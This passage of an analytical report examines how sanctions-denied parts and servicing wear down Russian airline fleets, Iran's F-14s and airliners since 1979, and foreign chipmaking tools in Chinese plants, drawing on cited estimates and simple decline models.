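Some idle aircraft have also returned. S7 has brought two A320neos back from long storage since Kommersant's count, according to ch-aviation's *Russia's S7 recovers two A320neo jets from lengthy storage*. But the shortage persists, and the government is still looking abroad for aircraft. In October, Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as illegally re-registered Western fleet falls apart* (2026) reported that Moscow had proposed hiring Vietnamese aircraft with crews and maintenance. The aircraft would be Airbuses or Boeings, so Vietnamese carriers would risk American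 sanctions. In November the Russian government decided to let airlines keep their unreturned leased jets until the end of 2028, two years longer than planned.

New Russian aircraft have done little to fill the gap. Under the state programme, 93 were due by the start of 2026, but airlines and other civil operators received only 13. Twelve were Superjets, and the other was a Tupolev reportedly used to transport a deputy prime minister.

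### Which parts fail first

Engines account for most of the groundings with a known cause. Engine problems grounded S7's idle jets and those at Azur Air, where inspectors from the aviation agency cleared only six of 23 aircraft to fly. Engine faults also took Superjets out of service at Red Wings and at Rossiya, part of Aeroflot Group, in the same month. An engine's hottest parts wear with every flight, and its rotating discs can be used for only a fixed number of flights. Line mechanics can change some engine accessories, but an overhaul requires a specialised workshop.

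Customs records show which other parts the airlines need. BlackSeaNews' *Russia's Circumvention of Sanctions to Sustain Civil Aviation in 2025* lists carbon brakes, landing gear, cockpit displays, navigation systems and hydraulic components among the priorities. Brakes wear out quickly even in well-maintained fleets, so large imports of them don't indicate unusual deterioration. Electronics fail less predictably, and one failed unit can ground an aircraft.

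In November 2022, a Ural Airlines Airbus had been idle for three days when an American-made navigation device with a declared value of over $250,000 arrived, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Cyprus Mail, *How Russia keeps its fleet of Western jets in the air* (2023). The aircraft was flying again a week later. Ural had imported more than 20 of these devices since the invasion. For this kind of fault, sanctions delay the repair by days or weeks and raise the price of the part, as long as someone is willing to sell it.

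Wide-body jets are harder to supply with parts. Fewer of them exist worldwide, so their parts are scarcer and cost more. Russia's fleets of each type are also small, so an unlucky run of failures in one part leaves few working copies to take from other aircraft. In February 2026, UNITED24 Media's *Sanctions ground over a third of Russia’s long-haul passenger planes* reported that fewer than 60 of Russia's 93 foreign wide-bodies were operational. Rossiya was flying two of its eight Boeing 747s and four of its ten 777s in June.

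Heavy inspections limit flying more gradually. Airliners need a thorough inspection, called a C check, every 18 months to two years, and a deeper one, called a D check, every six to twelve years. A jet that had its D check just before the invasion will need the next one in 2028 at the earliest, so some of the damage from the cutoff is still to come. Kommersant's sources expect aircraft to leave service faster from 2027, as they age and reach the end of their permitted service life, with the Superjets worst affected.

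### The A320neo and its engines

The A320neo family is Airbus's newer, more fuel-efficient version of the A320. UNITED24 Media reports that the number active in Russia has fallen by about three-quarters, and it blames Pratt & Whitney engines that need servicing by their maker. In 2023 Pratt & Whitney also disclosed that contaminated metal powder had gone into turbine and compressor discs for these engines made over several years, and that the discs could crack early. Airlines in many countries had to remove engines for inspection, and hundreds of jets stood idle waiting for workshop space.

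Outside Russia, the maker could organise a repair campaign. Russian airlines' engines have the same defect, but the airlines have no legal access to the new discs or the instructions. They also cannot use engines from their earlier A320s, because those engines do not fit a neo.

No public count seems to separate the defect from ordinary wear, and Kommersant's figures give only a rough range. If the defect grounded all 45 idle neos, it would account for about 70 percent of the 63 aircraft above the normal level. But Airbus also sells the type with CFM engines, which don't have the defect, and the breakdown lists engine trouble only for S7. If the defect is limited to S7's 32 jets, it accounts for about half of the excess.

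Even that probably overstates the defect's effect. After more than four years, some of these engines would have needed an overhaul anyway, and Russian airlines would have had trouble getting one. The defect probably brought forward groundings that the cutoff would otherwise have spread over several more years. It did so much damage only because the airlines could not get the repair.

### Parts that still reach Russia

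The rest of the fleet keeps flying mainly because parts still reach Russia despite the sanctions. According to the most widely repeated figure, China exported at least $961 million of aircraft parts to Russia between March 2022 and February 2026, about four times as much as in the four years before.

The $961 million figure, which several outlets have repeated, very likely comes from a Bloomberg investigation of May 2026. JBizNews' *Russia’s Airlines Keep Flying as Shadow Parts Network Beats Sanctions* credits customs records from Trade Data Monitor, a company that compiles trade statistics. UNITED24 Media gives the same amount next to data from another such company, Big Trade Data, and cites The Moscow Times of 27 May. Komersant Ukrainian's *Where did Russia source critical components for civil aviation in 2025?*, published the same day, cites Bloomberg. It omits the $961 million but has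 the same count of 838 Russian passenger aircraft and the same "at least 30" exporting companies.

The $961 million is a total for aircraft parts from China, and nothing in these accounts limits it to Western-made ones. It also leaves out every other route. Other investigators have tried to count the trade more directly:

| Estimate | Period | Amount | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters: parts to Russian airlines | May 2022 to June 2023 | at least $1.2 billion | $1.0 billion |
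| Yle: Airbus and Boeing parts | Feb 2022 to Sept 2024 | about €1 billion | €0.4 billion |
| Chinese exports of aircraft parts | March 2022 to Feb 2026 | at least $961 million | $0.24 billion |
| Dossier: illicit Airbus and Boeing parts | not stated | – | about $1 billion |

The estimates overlap, so they can't be added. Yle, the Finnish public broadcaster, warned that the true volume could be higher than it found (The Moscow Times, *Russia has imported 1 bln euros in sanctioned aircraft parts since 2022*, 2025). Russia has also stopped publishing detailed trade statistics, which makes later years harder to check. This November, BlackSeaNews reported in *ФСБ контролює підпільні постачання для Boeing і Airbus до РФ* a finding by Dossier, a Russian investigative group opposed to the Kremlin, that one group of companies had met up to half of the largest airlines' needs for scarce components.

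Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service estimates in *russia’s aviation industry has no replacement for Western aircraft* that Russian carriers keep more than 700 aircraft airworthy by importing parts and dismantling other aircraft. Imports of about $1 billion a year are large for a fleet of this size, at about $1.4 million per aircraft. Some of that money goes to intermediaries rather than parts.

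Lanetsky estimates that as many as 50 complete engines also reach Russian carriers each year. JBizNews reports that a Florida supplier sold one of them, an engine for older A320s, to an Indian company in December 2025 for about $3.6 million. Two weeks later, another Indian company shipped it to S7 for about $5.75 million. The 60 percent markup was far above the 10 to 15 percent commission that BlackSeaNews gives as usual for expensive components.

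The BlackSeaNews review also gives a larger figure of 1,920 "engine transactions" worth $353 million over two years. They averaged only about $184,000, so most must have been for engine components. CFM products made up 76 percent of the value. CFM makes engines for the older A320s and Boeing 737s, the types that have kept flying best.

Western enforcement has rerouted the trade in aircraft parts but has not stopped it. In 2022 and 2023 the main routes ran through the United Arab Emirates and Turkey. After pressure on both countries, more shipments went through India, and intermediaries set up longer chains of companies in several countries. The United States sanctioned 12 Indian firms in October 2024. In a more recent US case, a Belarusian woman was sentenced to a year and a day in prison for sending components through Armenia (ch-aviation, *US jails Belarusian woman over Russia aircraft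 parts exports*).

Airlines have also imported whole aircraft. The Insider traced a 2011 Airbus A320 that left storage in Istanbul in April 2026, flew to Oman and arrived in Moscow a month later with a Russian registration. Severo-Zapad, the small airline that imported it, had brought in an A320neo in 2024.

### Donor aircraft, foreign workshops and old types

By August 2022, Aeroflot and other carriers were stripping parts from some aircraft to keep others flying, according to AviTrader's *Western sanctions force Russian airlines to use ‘Christmas trees’ to keep aircraft* (2022). The aviation agency formally allowed this cannibalization at the end of that year. Novaya Gazeta Europe suggested in 2023 that it had probably involved 25 to 30 percent of the fleet, but noted that precise data did not exist. These aircraft were not necessarily scrapped, since a jet stripped of one part may fly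 again.

Airlines also buy aircraft to dismantle for parts. RBC-Ukraine reports a deal worth about $130 million, financed by Russia's National Wealth Fund, in which the cargo company Volga-Dnepr transferred freighters to Aeroflot solely for dismantling. RBC-Ukraine describes this as the first such transfer to a Russian passenger airline. The sanctions had left cargo aircraft with less work, so Aeroflot could gain parts without giving up passenger seats. Dismantled aircraft help for some years, but the supply of parts from them is finite.

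Ukraine's military intelligence makes the stronger claim that Russia is dismantling even new, fully equipped aircraft, Euromaidan Press' *Intelligence* reports. The scarcest part limits how many aircraft a fleet can fly, so dismantling new ones could make sense if they contain that part. It would still be a sign of severe shortage, and the claim needs better evidence than a statement from the opposing side.

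When Russian workshops cannot repair a component, intermediaries export it under foreign ownership, have it repaired and bring it back through companies set up only for that purpose. Some whole aircraft have also gone abroad. Aeroflot sent an Airbus A330 to Iran for maintenance in 2023, and Dagaeva reported that year that Turkey was still servicing the airline's jets even though the United States had threatened fines and prison sentences. Iranian engineers have decades of practice in maintaining aircraft under sanctions, but the known cases of aircraft serviced abroad are too few to explain the condition of a fleet of hundreds.

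Plans to revive retired aircraft face the same limit. Russian Life (2026), citing the newspaper Izvestia, reports that there are enough parts to restore two Boeing 747s but no equipment in Russia to rebuild them, so the work might have to be done in "friendly countries". Russian carriers have also received more than ten revived Tu-204s, Tu-214s, An-148s and Il-96s, some of them 30 years old. These types have Soviet roots and don't depend on Boeing or Airbus. Ten or so aircraft replace about two months of losses at the 2024 rate.

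*Wings Still Clipped?* (Salisbury, 2025), a study of Russian military and civil aviation for King's College London, concludes that this mixture of smuggling, substitution and foreign help has had limited success. Salisbury expects the long-term outcome to depend on whether Russia can obtain advanced technology. Airlines' experience supports that view, since they have found several ways to get parts for common older jets but hardly any way to overhaul the newest engines.

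### Safety

An airline can keep its fleet large by flying aircraft it would once have grounded. Safety records might show whether this is happening, but the public ones are of poor quality.

Novaya Gazeta Europe found that foreign aircraft accounted for around 60 percent of incidents in the first eight months of 2023, a share that had never exceeded 40 percent before. The share would also rise if Russian-made aircraft had fewer incidents. Foreign aircraft carried about 95 percent of traffic before the war, so even the higher share may have been low for how much they flew. The increase is still a warning because it came soon after the manufacturers left.

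The evidence on engine failures is similarly uncertain. JBizNews reports 11 on Russian civil aircraft between 1 December 2024 and 20 January 2025, more than double the number in the same weeks a year earlier. Kyiv Independent's *Russia’s airlines face growing crisis as sanctions strangle aircraft maintenance* gives the same 11 failures but compares them with the previous two months. Both comparisons rest on small numbers, so chance could easily explain part of the rise. If the earlier count was five and the underlying rate had not changed, at least 11 of the 16 failures would fall in the second period about one time in ten.

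Counts over longer periods also suggest that incidents are rising. JBizNews cites independent monitors who estimate an increase of about 25 percent a year. BlackSeaNews counted dozens of serious engine failures and over 100 unscheduled landings in the first seven months of 2025. Such monitors depend on what crews, passengers and officials disclose, and they may find more incidents simply because they look harder. The counts also do not account for the amount of flying.

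Both governments also have reasons to stress the danger. Ukraine wants to show that sanctions hurt Russia, and Russian officials argued at the UN's civil aviation organisation in 2025 that restrictions on parts endanger passengers. However, *Russia Is Betting on the MC-21 to Reverse Its Aviation Decline* (Roslyakov, 2026) reports that industry insiders think Russia has so far avoided a safety crisis, although they expect the fleet to keep shrinking.

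The worst recent accident occurred in July 2025, when an An-24, a Soviet-designed turboprop, crashed and killed all 48 people aboard. According to BlackSeaNews, inspections after the crash found that its operator, Angara Airlines, had falsified maintenance logs, ignored mandatory safety orders and used unqualified technicians. The crash provides little evidence about the effects of losing access to Boeing and Airbus parts, but these findings are evidence of weak supervision, which would matter even more for aircraft whose makers no longer support them.

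Russia has loosened its rules. It has legalised cannibalization and is trying to extend the permitted life of existing aircraft. In May 2026 it invited bids for a $60.6 million contract to extend the Superjet's permitted life, with the work due by the end of 2028, according to the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *moscow Extending the Service Life of Irreplaceable Aircraft* (2026). Manufacturers also extend service lives after tests and analysis, so an extension isn't reckless in itself, but it is riskier when nobody accepts responsibility for the engine's design.

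Even so, the regulator still grounds aircraft. Its inspection at Azur Air grounded most of the airline's fleet at the start of the holiday season.

### The annual loss rate

The records can be turned into annual rates with the exponential formula, but each measures something slightly different.

| Basis | Loss per year |
|---|---|
| Idle aircraft above the normal 10 percent, all eleven airlines | about 2% |
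| The same, without Aeroflot Group | about 5% |
| Aircraft lost in 2024, out of roughly 1,200 | about 5% |
| Russian aviation agency's worst case of 339 aircraft lost in five years | about 7% |
| A320neo family in service | about a third |

The first two rows spread the excess of idle aircraft in June 2026 over the 52 months since the invasion. Counting every such aircraft as lost overstates the losses, while leaving out those already scrapped understates them. The fourth row uses the worst case that Dmitry Yadrov, the head of Russia's aviation agency, gave in October 2025, which covers about 230 Russian-made and 109 foreign-made aircraft. The last row assumes the fall of three-quarters took about four years.

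The fleet as a whole is best described as shrinking by 2 to 5 percent a year. Data from the aviation analysts Cirium, quoted by Komersant Ukrainian, suggest that the rate may be even lower for ordinary Boeings and Airbuses. Apart from the A320neo family, their numbers have been fairly stable since 2023.

This rate reflects only partial denial. The airlines lost the manufacturers' engineers and data, but they kept buying parts for about $1 billion a year. Lanetsky's figure of 50 engines is enough for 25 twin-engine jets, or about 5 percent of the roughly 460 Boeings and Airbuses that Russian airlines operate. Without those engines, and once spares and donors had run out, another 5 percent of the jets could stop flying each year, raising the loss rate to 7 to 10 percent. That estimate doesn't account for losing the brakes, electronics and other parts that now come through Dubai or India. The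 A320neo is closer to complete denial, since almost nobody outside the manufacturer's network can repair its engines, but its loss rate of a third a year is partly due to a defect that most of the fleet doesn't have.

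## Iran's American-built aircraft after 1979

Iran's air force lost its American suppliers in 1979, and some of the fighters it owned then were probably still flying in early 2026. Its experience covers a much longer period than that of Russian airlines, which lost their Western suppliers less than five years ago.

The F-14 Tomcat was the most advanced of Iran's American-built aircraft. Iran ordered 80 in the 1970s, along with spare parts and replacement engines for ten years, and received 79, according to The Space Review's *The last days of the Persian Cats*. The US Navy was the only other operator, so no third country had parts to sell. Iran's other American fighters, the F-4 and the F-5, served in air forces around the world. The CIA's *Status of Iranian Armed Forces* (November 1979) listed 77 F-14s, 205 F-4s, 51 C-130 transports and 28 Boeing airliners in civil use.

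American support ended in stages. Washington banned military sales in March 1979, a month after the revolution, and had suspended export licences by November, when Iranian students took hostages at the US embassy. About 40,000 American advisers left, according to *Iran's Air Forces* (Nadimi, 2005). President Carter added a general trade embargo in April 1980, and most US allies followed within two months.

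The loss of skilled people did damage before the full embargo began. A pilot quoted in Air & Space Magazine's *Persian Cats* recalls that many Iranian technicians left with the Americans, and that the new regime jailed some of the others and murdered several. By mid-September 1979 all the navy's anti-submarine helicopters were out of service, which the CIA blamed on poor maintenance as well as missing parts.

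### What analysts expected

In May 1980 the CIA's *Iran* forecast that, at the current rate of deterioration, "few, if any, of Iran's F-14s" would be airworthy after December. Ground crews were already stripping many of them for parts. The CIA thought that about half of the F-4s and more than half of the F-5s were operational, but that they could sustain intensive combat for only a few days. When war with Iraq broke out that September, Pinder's *Iran forces crippled by embargo on spares* reported that defence experts had told Reuters the embargo had probably crippled Iran's air defences.

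Within days of the first clashes, Iran had about a dozen F-14s back on patrol. The CIA had based its forecast on the decline during a year of purges and disorder. That kind of decline is reversible, and the air force could release a pilot from prison much faster than it could replace a worn-out engine. The CIA also stated its forecast more firmly than its evidence justified, since it conceded in the same memorandum that nobody could validly judge how many F-14s were working at the time.

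The CIA was right about the direction, however. By 1984 most of Iran's F-14s could not fly.

### How many F-14s could fly

Two CIA studies from 1984 give the most careful early figures. *Operational Status of Iranian Aircraft* used satellite images and counted any aircraft that seemed capable of flight. *Iran's Air Force*, finished six months later, estimated how many were fully operational. Air & Space Magazine drew largely on interviews with Iranian pilots.

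Later figures come from military news sites and aviation writers. These sources include StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2015), a Flight Global survey cited in The National Interest's *Made in USA* (2019), and Jalopnik's *Iran Was The Last Country Flying The F-14 Tomcat, Here's Why*. The Space Review quotes an estimate by Tom Cooper, a historian who has written several books on Iran's F-14s.

| Date | F-14s | What the figure covers | Source |
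|---|---|---|---|
| September 1980 | 30 of 76 | operational | CIA |
| Early in the war | about 60 | number Iran tried to keep operational | Air & Space Magazine |
| December 1983 | 14–20 | capable of flight | CIA |
| July 1984 | 10–15 of 70 | fully operational | CIA |
| 1984 | 40 | operational | Air & Space Magazine |
| 1985 | 25 | flown over Tehran in one display | StrategyPage |
| 1986 | 25 | operational | Air & Space Magazine |
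| 2015 | at least 12 of about 30 | flyable | StrategyPage |
| 2019 | about 24 | in the air force's service | The National Interest |
| Early 2024 | up to 10 | owned, airworthy or not | Jalopnik |
| Before the 2026 war | 10 | operational | Cooper, in The Space Review |

The figures for 1984 differ by a factor of about three. The CIA could have counted too few, because it assumed that sheltered aircraft with no visible activity around them were not operational. A fighter saved for emergencies would have looked the same. The pilots had their reputation to defend, and Air & Space Magazine itself warns that people tampered with the air force's records during and after the war.

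If the 1985 display happened as StrategyPage describes, it supports a number above the CIA's. But an air force can get more jets into the air for one afternoon than it can keep ready for combat. About 15 to 30 flyable F-14s in the mid-1980s would fit most of the evidence. The CIA's figure for September 1980 is less certain than it looks because it was calculated by multiplying 76 aircraft by an assumed readiness rate of 40 percent.

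Recent estimates are no more precise. They range from a handful of airworthy F-14s to as many as 25, according to TWZ's *Iranian F-14 Tomcats Meet Their Doom In Israeli Airstrikes* (2026). Most of the surviving airframes could not fly, according to TWZ's *Iranian F-14 ‘Persian Tomcats’ Obliterated In Israeli Airstrike* (2025), and the two that Israel destroyed in Tehran in June 2025 had stood outdoors for years.

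In March 2026 Israel bombed the air base at Isfahan, which probably held all of Iran's remaining F-14s, according to The Aviationist's *Israeli Air Force Strikes Iranian F-14 Tomcat Fleet at Isfahan Air Base* (2026). Analysts disagreed about the damage shown in satellite images taken on 9 March. TWZ identified two or three destroyed F-14s and The Space Review at least eight, though Cooper thinks some of those were wooden decoys. The attack may have ended the F-14's service, in which case we can't know how much longer Iran could have kept it flying.

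### Flyable jets with failing equipment

An F-14 that could still fly was often much less capable than a new one. The aircraft's main advantages were its powerful radar and the long-range Phoenix missile. In September 1980, most of Iran's F-14s either could not fly or had radars that didn't work. The radar remained unreliable for decades, and TWZ describes a fleet in which some jets had fully working radars and others had weaker ones.

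The F-14's Phoenix missiles became unusable before the aircraft did. Iran had received 284 of them, but each needed a thermal battery to fire, and Air & Space Magazine reports that a lack of batteries stopped their use in 1986. Crews could still fly the F-14 with other weapons and use its radar to guide other fighters.

In late 1983 the CIA's satellite count of Iran's operational aircraft rose slightly, though the agency had expected it to fall. The agency suggested that mechanics had become better at cannibalizing aircraft for parts, or that the air force was flying more aircraft with broken subsystems. If the second explanation is right, the count rose because Iran lowered its standard for which aircraft could fly.

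### How Iran kept aircraft in service

In 1980 Iran flew its F-4s and F-5s perhaps 10 to 20 percent as much as before the revolution, partly because commanders feared using up the American spares. At that rate, ten years' worth of parts would last 50 to 100 years if wear depended only on hours flown, but seals and electronics also age in storage, and the CIA warned that disuse itself causes faults in complicated aircraft. The war with Iraq then forced Iran to fly more, though it still used its F-14s sparingly, mostly to guard important sites such as the oil terminal at Khark Island.

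Mechanics took many of the parts from grounded aircraft. By 1984 more than 150 fighters, two-thirds of those left, were out of action for lack of parts or proper maintenance, and mechanics had stripped most of them. The CIA reported that almost no usable parts remained on the stripped aircraft. StrategyPage, however, describes a donor F-14 that returned to service after 14 years on the ground.

Iran could most easily buy simple items abroad, such as tyres and seats. It also bought some electronics, usually at inflated prices and through indirect routes. Parts for the F-14 were almost impossible to obtain because only American companies made them. The F-4 and F-5 were easier to supply. Iran still had roughly 40 of each in 2006, which StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2006) attributes to their wide use abroad.

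Iran still got some F-14 parts from the United States despite the embargo. Reagan administration officials secretly sold arms to Iran in the mid-1980s, in what became known as the Iran-Contra affair, and Jalopnik reports that the sales included F-14 parts. Arms dealers later bought surplus parts from the US government and resold them to Iran. When the US Navy retired its own F-14s in 2006, the authorities had many of them shredded to keep their parts from reaching Iran.

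In 1984, about 120 hired foreign technicians did or supervised Iran's most difficult aircraft maintenance. Even with their help, a major overhaul of an F-4 took four to six months, twice as long as before the war.

Early attempts at local manufacture had little success, including a 1984 effort by the state company Iran Aircraft Industries to make F-4 engine parts with Swiss and Filipino help. Later governments claimed to have upgraded the F-14 with Iranian systems. Some of this work was probably real, given how long the jets flew, but Iran has released no photographs of a modernised cockpit.

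Air & Space Magazine blames the shrinking fleet on heavy flying and a lack of qualified mechanics, and rejects the usual explanation of missing parts. The CIA thought missing parts played a key role. The shortage of mechanics may have mattered more at first, when so many had just left. Parts probably mattered more later, as Iran trained new mechanics and ran out of aircraft to strip for parts.

### Airliners and transports

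Transport aircraft fared much better than fighters in the first years of the same embargo. At the end of 1983 the CIA found 12 Boeing 747s operational and none grounded, and 28 to 37 C-130s operational and one to three not. These aircraft faced far less combat than the fighters, and the Boeings had civilian versions. Iran re-registered military Boeings as civilian and bought parts for them. The Press (1984), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that the national airline was buying spares for its 747s and 707s on the market as ordinary business. A 747 is at least as complicated as an F-4, so access to parts explains the difference better than simplicity does.

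The 2015 nuclear agreement briefly reopened legal supply by lifting many sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. IranAir, the national airline, ordered nearly 200 new aircraft. According to ch-aviation's *Washington orders suppliers to axe Iran aircraft contracts*, the airline had received only three Airbuses and eight ATR turboprops when the United States left the agreement in May 2018 and the Treasury moved to cancel Airbus's and Boeing's export licences. Five more ATRs arrived that August, just before American sanctions returned.

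The rest of the fleet kept ageing. In October 2026 Iran withdrew 41 McDonnell Douglas airliners over possible engine defects, the German news agency dpa reported in *Iran zieht 41 Flugzeuge aus dem Verkehr* (2026). Boeing took over McDonnell Douglas in 1997 and soon stopped building its airliners, so these jets are probably all at least 25 years old.

Some of the grounded MD jets had not broken down. Iran's security authorities had warned the regulator that flying them was dangerous, and a member of parliament accused airlines of using the high price of parts as an excuse. A deputy roads minister said the jets could fly "from now on" only if the operator had fully carried out the regulator's safety orders (عسگری, 2026, *اعلام جزئیات توقف عملیات پروازی هواپیماهایMD/ با جان مردم بازی نمی‌کنیم!*). The wording suggests that some had been flying without the required repairs, though they would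 have counted as working aircraft before October.

Iranian mechanics can still do demanding work. Press TV reported in *Iran Air Airbus A319 returns to service after in-house engine repair* (2026) that an IranAir A319 returned to service in September after the airline repaired its engine itself. Press TV is state media and has a reason to advertise such successes. IranAir also planned to bring back its only 747 Combi, which carries passengers and freight on one deck, within weeks, according to ch-aviation's *IranAir to resume B747 Combi ops, A321 will wait* (2026). The A321, the first aircraft to arrive under the nuclear agreement, has to wait longer.

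Accidents are weak evidence of how much the embargo damaged Iranian aircraft. A C-130 that crashed into a Tehran apartment block in December 2005 drew attention to the country's maintenance problems, but old aircraft also crash in countries with full access to parts. Iran's own count of F-14 losses in the war with Iraq includes seven accidents. Some faults were deliberate. The CIA reported that feuding ground crews had sabotaged fighters, causing one crash and several emergency landings.

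The United States is now trying to close the remaining supply routes. It has sanctioned 27 more Iranian airlines and, for the first time, foreign suppliers and middlemen, according to *Irans Flottenkrise* (Mina, 2026). Mina also blames Iran's own decisions for the state of the fleet.

### A steep fall, then a long plateau

The effect of denied parts and servicing is hardest to judge for the F-4, because Iran lost about 100 of its 195 in the first four years of the war. It is easier to see in the F-14, which had few combat losses. The CIA counted six by 1984, and The National Interest's *The F-14 Tomcat is the Backbone of the Iranian Air Force* lists eight losses for the whole war, including one aircraft whose crew defected. At least 55 more F-14s were out of action in 1984 for reasons other than combat.

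According to CIA figures, the number of operational F-14s fell by about 17 to 25 percent a year between September 1980 and July 1984. If ten were still operational in early 2026, the number fell by at most 1 percent a year over the next four decades. Air & Space Magazine's higher counts imply a fall of about 14 percent a year until 1986 and 2 percent a year after that. Both sets of figures show a steep early fall followed by a much slower decline, which a constant failure rate would not produce.

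A steady supply of parts would. If machines fail at rate r and the owner obtains enough parts each year to restore s of them, then:

dN/dt = s - rN

The fleet shrinks until the supply of parts covers its failures. It then settles at s/r aircraft, where s is the number of aircraft the parts can repair each year and r is the yearly failure rate. At an illustrative failure rate of 20 percent a year, Iran would need parts for 2.4 aircraft annually to keep 12 flying. The 55 grounded F-14s could have supplied those parts for about 23 years if every part on them had been good. Many were not, so smuggling, repair and local manufacture must have supplied the scarcest items, and light flying would have reduced the need.

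Iran's record cannot show how long the aircraft would have lasted under complete denial, because Iran started with a large stock of American spares and kept finding more. Without those supplies, the early decline in the number of flyable aircraft would probably have continued until almost none were left.

The plateau was useful to Iran because a few fighters can do a job by themselves. One or two F-14s could make an Iraqi formation turn back. But if Iran had needed 80 percent of the 79 aircraft it received, or about 63, working together, it would have fallen short from the start of the war, even by the most generous estimate.

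## Chipmaking tools in China and their suppliers' engineers

A chipmaking machine has less room for decline than an F-14, which could still patrol with a faulty radar. Chips don't work if the machine prints their patterns a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) out of place. China's advanced chip plants bought many of their machines from five foreign companies: ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. American rules already stop the three American companies from servicing those plants. ASML and Tokyo Electron still send engineers, so nobody has yet seen what a complete cutoff would do.

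### How a lithography machine works

A chip consists of dozens of patterned layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. A lithography machine prints the pattern for each layer by shining ultraviolet light through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating. Other machines then etch material away or add new material, and the wafer returns to the lithography machine for its next layer.

The most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of one to China in 2019, and Chinese chipmakers turned to deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The best of these are immersion machines, which keep a thin film of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. IO+ reports that Chinese engineers have used DUV machines to make advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend AI processors, by exposing each wafer several times. This method costs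 more and yields fewer good chips.

Inside an immersion machine, a stage carries the wafer under sensors that map its surface and locate marks left by earlier layers. A laser fires about 6,000 pulses of light a second. The light passes through the mask, and a column of lenses shrinks the mask's pattern to a quarter of its size. The mask and the wafer move in step during each exposure, and the machine makes about a hundred exposures to cover one wafer. It can process more than 200 wafers an hour.

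Each pattern has to line up with the ones beneath it. Engineers call any misalignment *overlay*. A good immersion machine keeps it to about 2 nanometres, roughly the width of ten silicon atoms.

### Why it needs constant care

The light source wears out quickly, because every pulse erodes the electrodes in the laser's gas-filled chamber. If the laser fires a third of the time, it produces about 63 billion pulses a year. A chamber lasts tens of billions of pulses, so a busy machine needs a new one about once a year, and fresh gas much more often.

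Other parts deteriorate more slowly. The table that holds wafers flat wears down as thousands of them rub against it, until it can't keep them flat enough. The water can leave residues, and years of ultraviolet light degrade the optics. Sensors, motors and heaters drift, so engineers measure the errors and update the software settings that correct them.

ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' plants for preventive maintenance, calibration and replacing parts. A chip plant has needed its suppliers' staff every week, whereas an airline's mechanics can do most routine work themselves and send an engine away every few years.

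### Precision falls before the machine stops

A plant's output is the product of five things:

good chips = machines × share of time running × wafers per hour × chips per wafer × yield

A plant's output of good chips can fall while every machine still works, because running time, speed and yield can all decline. Suppose the machines run 75 percent of the time instead of 90, work 10 percent more slowly, and have a yield of 40 percent instead of 50. The plant then makes 40 percent fewer good chips, although the number of working machines has not changed.

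Small losses of precision can ruin many chips because a chip, like the series system described earlier, works only if every layer is right. Suppose a chip has 30 critical exposures, each of which fails if its overlay error exceeds 3 nanometres. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 nanometre, 99.7 percent of exposures pass, and 92 percent of chips pass all 30. If the machine drifts until the standard deviation is 1.5 nanometres, 95.5 percent of exposures still pass, but only 25 percent of chips pass all 30.

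The plant can avoid most of that loss by measuring each wafer before etching it. When a pattern is out of place, workers can strip off the coating and print the layer again. The same drift then adds about 5 percent more exposures instead of ruining nearly three-quarters of the chips. But this depends on accurate measuring machines, which also need maintenance.

A plant can also use its least precise lithography machines for the coarser layers and save the most precise ones for the critical layers. Chinese plants have less room to do this because they use extra exposures in place of EUV, and each of those also needs a precise machine.

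### Etching, deposition and inspection

The other main tools differ in what fails and in how easily a Chinese plant could replace them.

| Tool | What wears or drifts | Early effect of neglect | Chinese alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | lasers, sensors, wafer tables, optics | misaligned layers, slower printing | few and less capable |
| Etching | chamber linings, wafer clamps, power generators | uneven patterns, stray particles | at or near the level needed |
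| Deposition | valves, heaters, gas nozzles | uneven films, stray particles | at or near the level needed |
| Inspection and measurement | light sources, detectors, calibration | faults found late or missed | partial |

The plasma that etches the wafer also wears away the etching machine's chamber. Etching machines therefore use up many parts, but most of these are rings, plates and linings that a capable workshop can copy. A plant has many etching chambers, so losing one has little effect on output. Deposition machines are similar, except that film builds up on their walls and technicians have to clean it off. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese-made machines of both kinds can technically do the work for advanced chips, though they may be slower and their makers would struggle to replace whole fleets quickly.

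A plant can keep making chips after an inspection machine fails, but it then discovers a fault days or weeks later, after processing thousands more wafers with the same fault. Losing a lithography machine is more serious because each one is expensive, few plants have spare capacity, and China has hardly any substitutes.

### Fujian Jinhua, 2018

Suppliers' staff have left Chinese plants before. In late 2018 Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed company, was preparing to mass-produce DRAM, the main working memory of computers, at a new plant that cost more than $5 billion. On 29 October the US Commerce Department announced it was adding Jinhua to its Entity List, which meant American suppliers would need a licence to sell to the company. Three days later the Justice Department published charges that Jinhua and its Taiwanese partner, UMC, had conspired to steal trade secrets from the American memory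 maker Micron.

Within days of the cutoff, American toolmakers withdrew the engineers who were installing and adjusting machines at Jinhua's plant, which never reached mass production as planned. The Financial Times reported in January 2019 that Jinhua would halt production in March, about four months after the cutoff. The company survived, and an American judge acquitted it in February 2024.

The Jinhua case provides little evidence of how installed machines decline, because the production line was still incomplete. It also doesn't prove that a plant can't work without its suppliers. UMC, which was developing the manufacturing process, suspended its work at about the same time as Jinhua lost the suppliers' engineers, and the criminal case would also have discouraged other partners. The case shows that suppliers' engineers are hardest to replace at the start, when a plant has no experienced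 staff and nobody has yet made the machines work together.

### Yangtze Memory, 2022

Yangtze Memory, which makes flash storage chips in Wuhan, had been in mass production for years when engineers from its American suppliers left. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department published rules that barred American citizens, residents and companies from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence. Within a week KLA and Lam Research had pulled out staff based at Yangtze Memory, according to the Wall Street Journal. They also paused support for installed machines and stopped installing new ones. The US government put Yangtze Memory on the Entity List that December.

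The restrictions hurt Yangtze Memory. The South China Morning Post reported in January 2023 that the company was cutting about a tenth of its staff. The loss of new American machines also delayed its expansion. The market research firm TrendForce had said after the listing that the company might leave the market for advanced flash memory by 2024.

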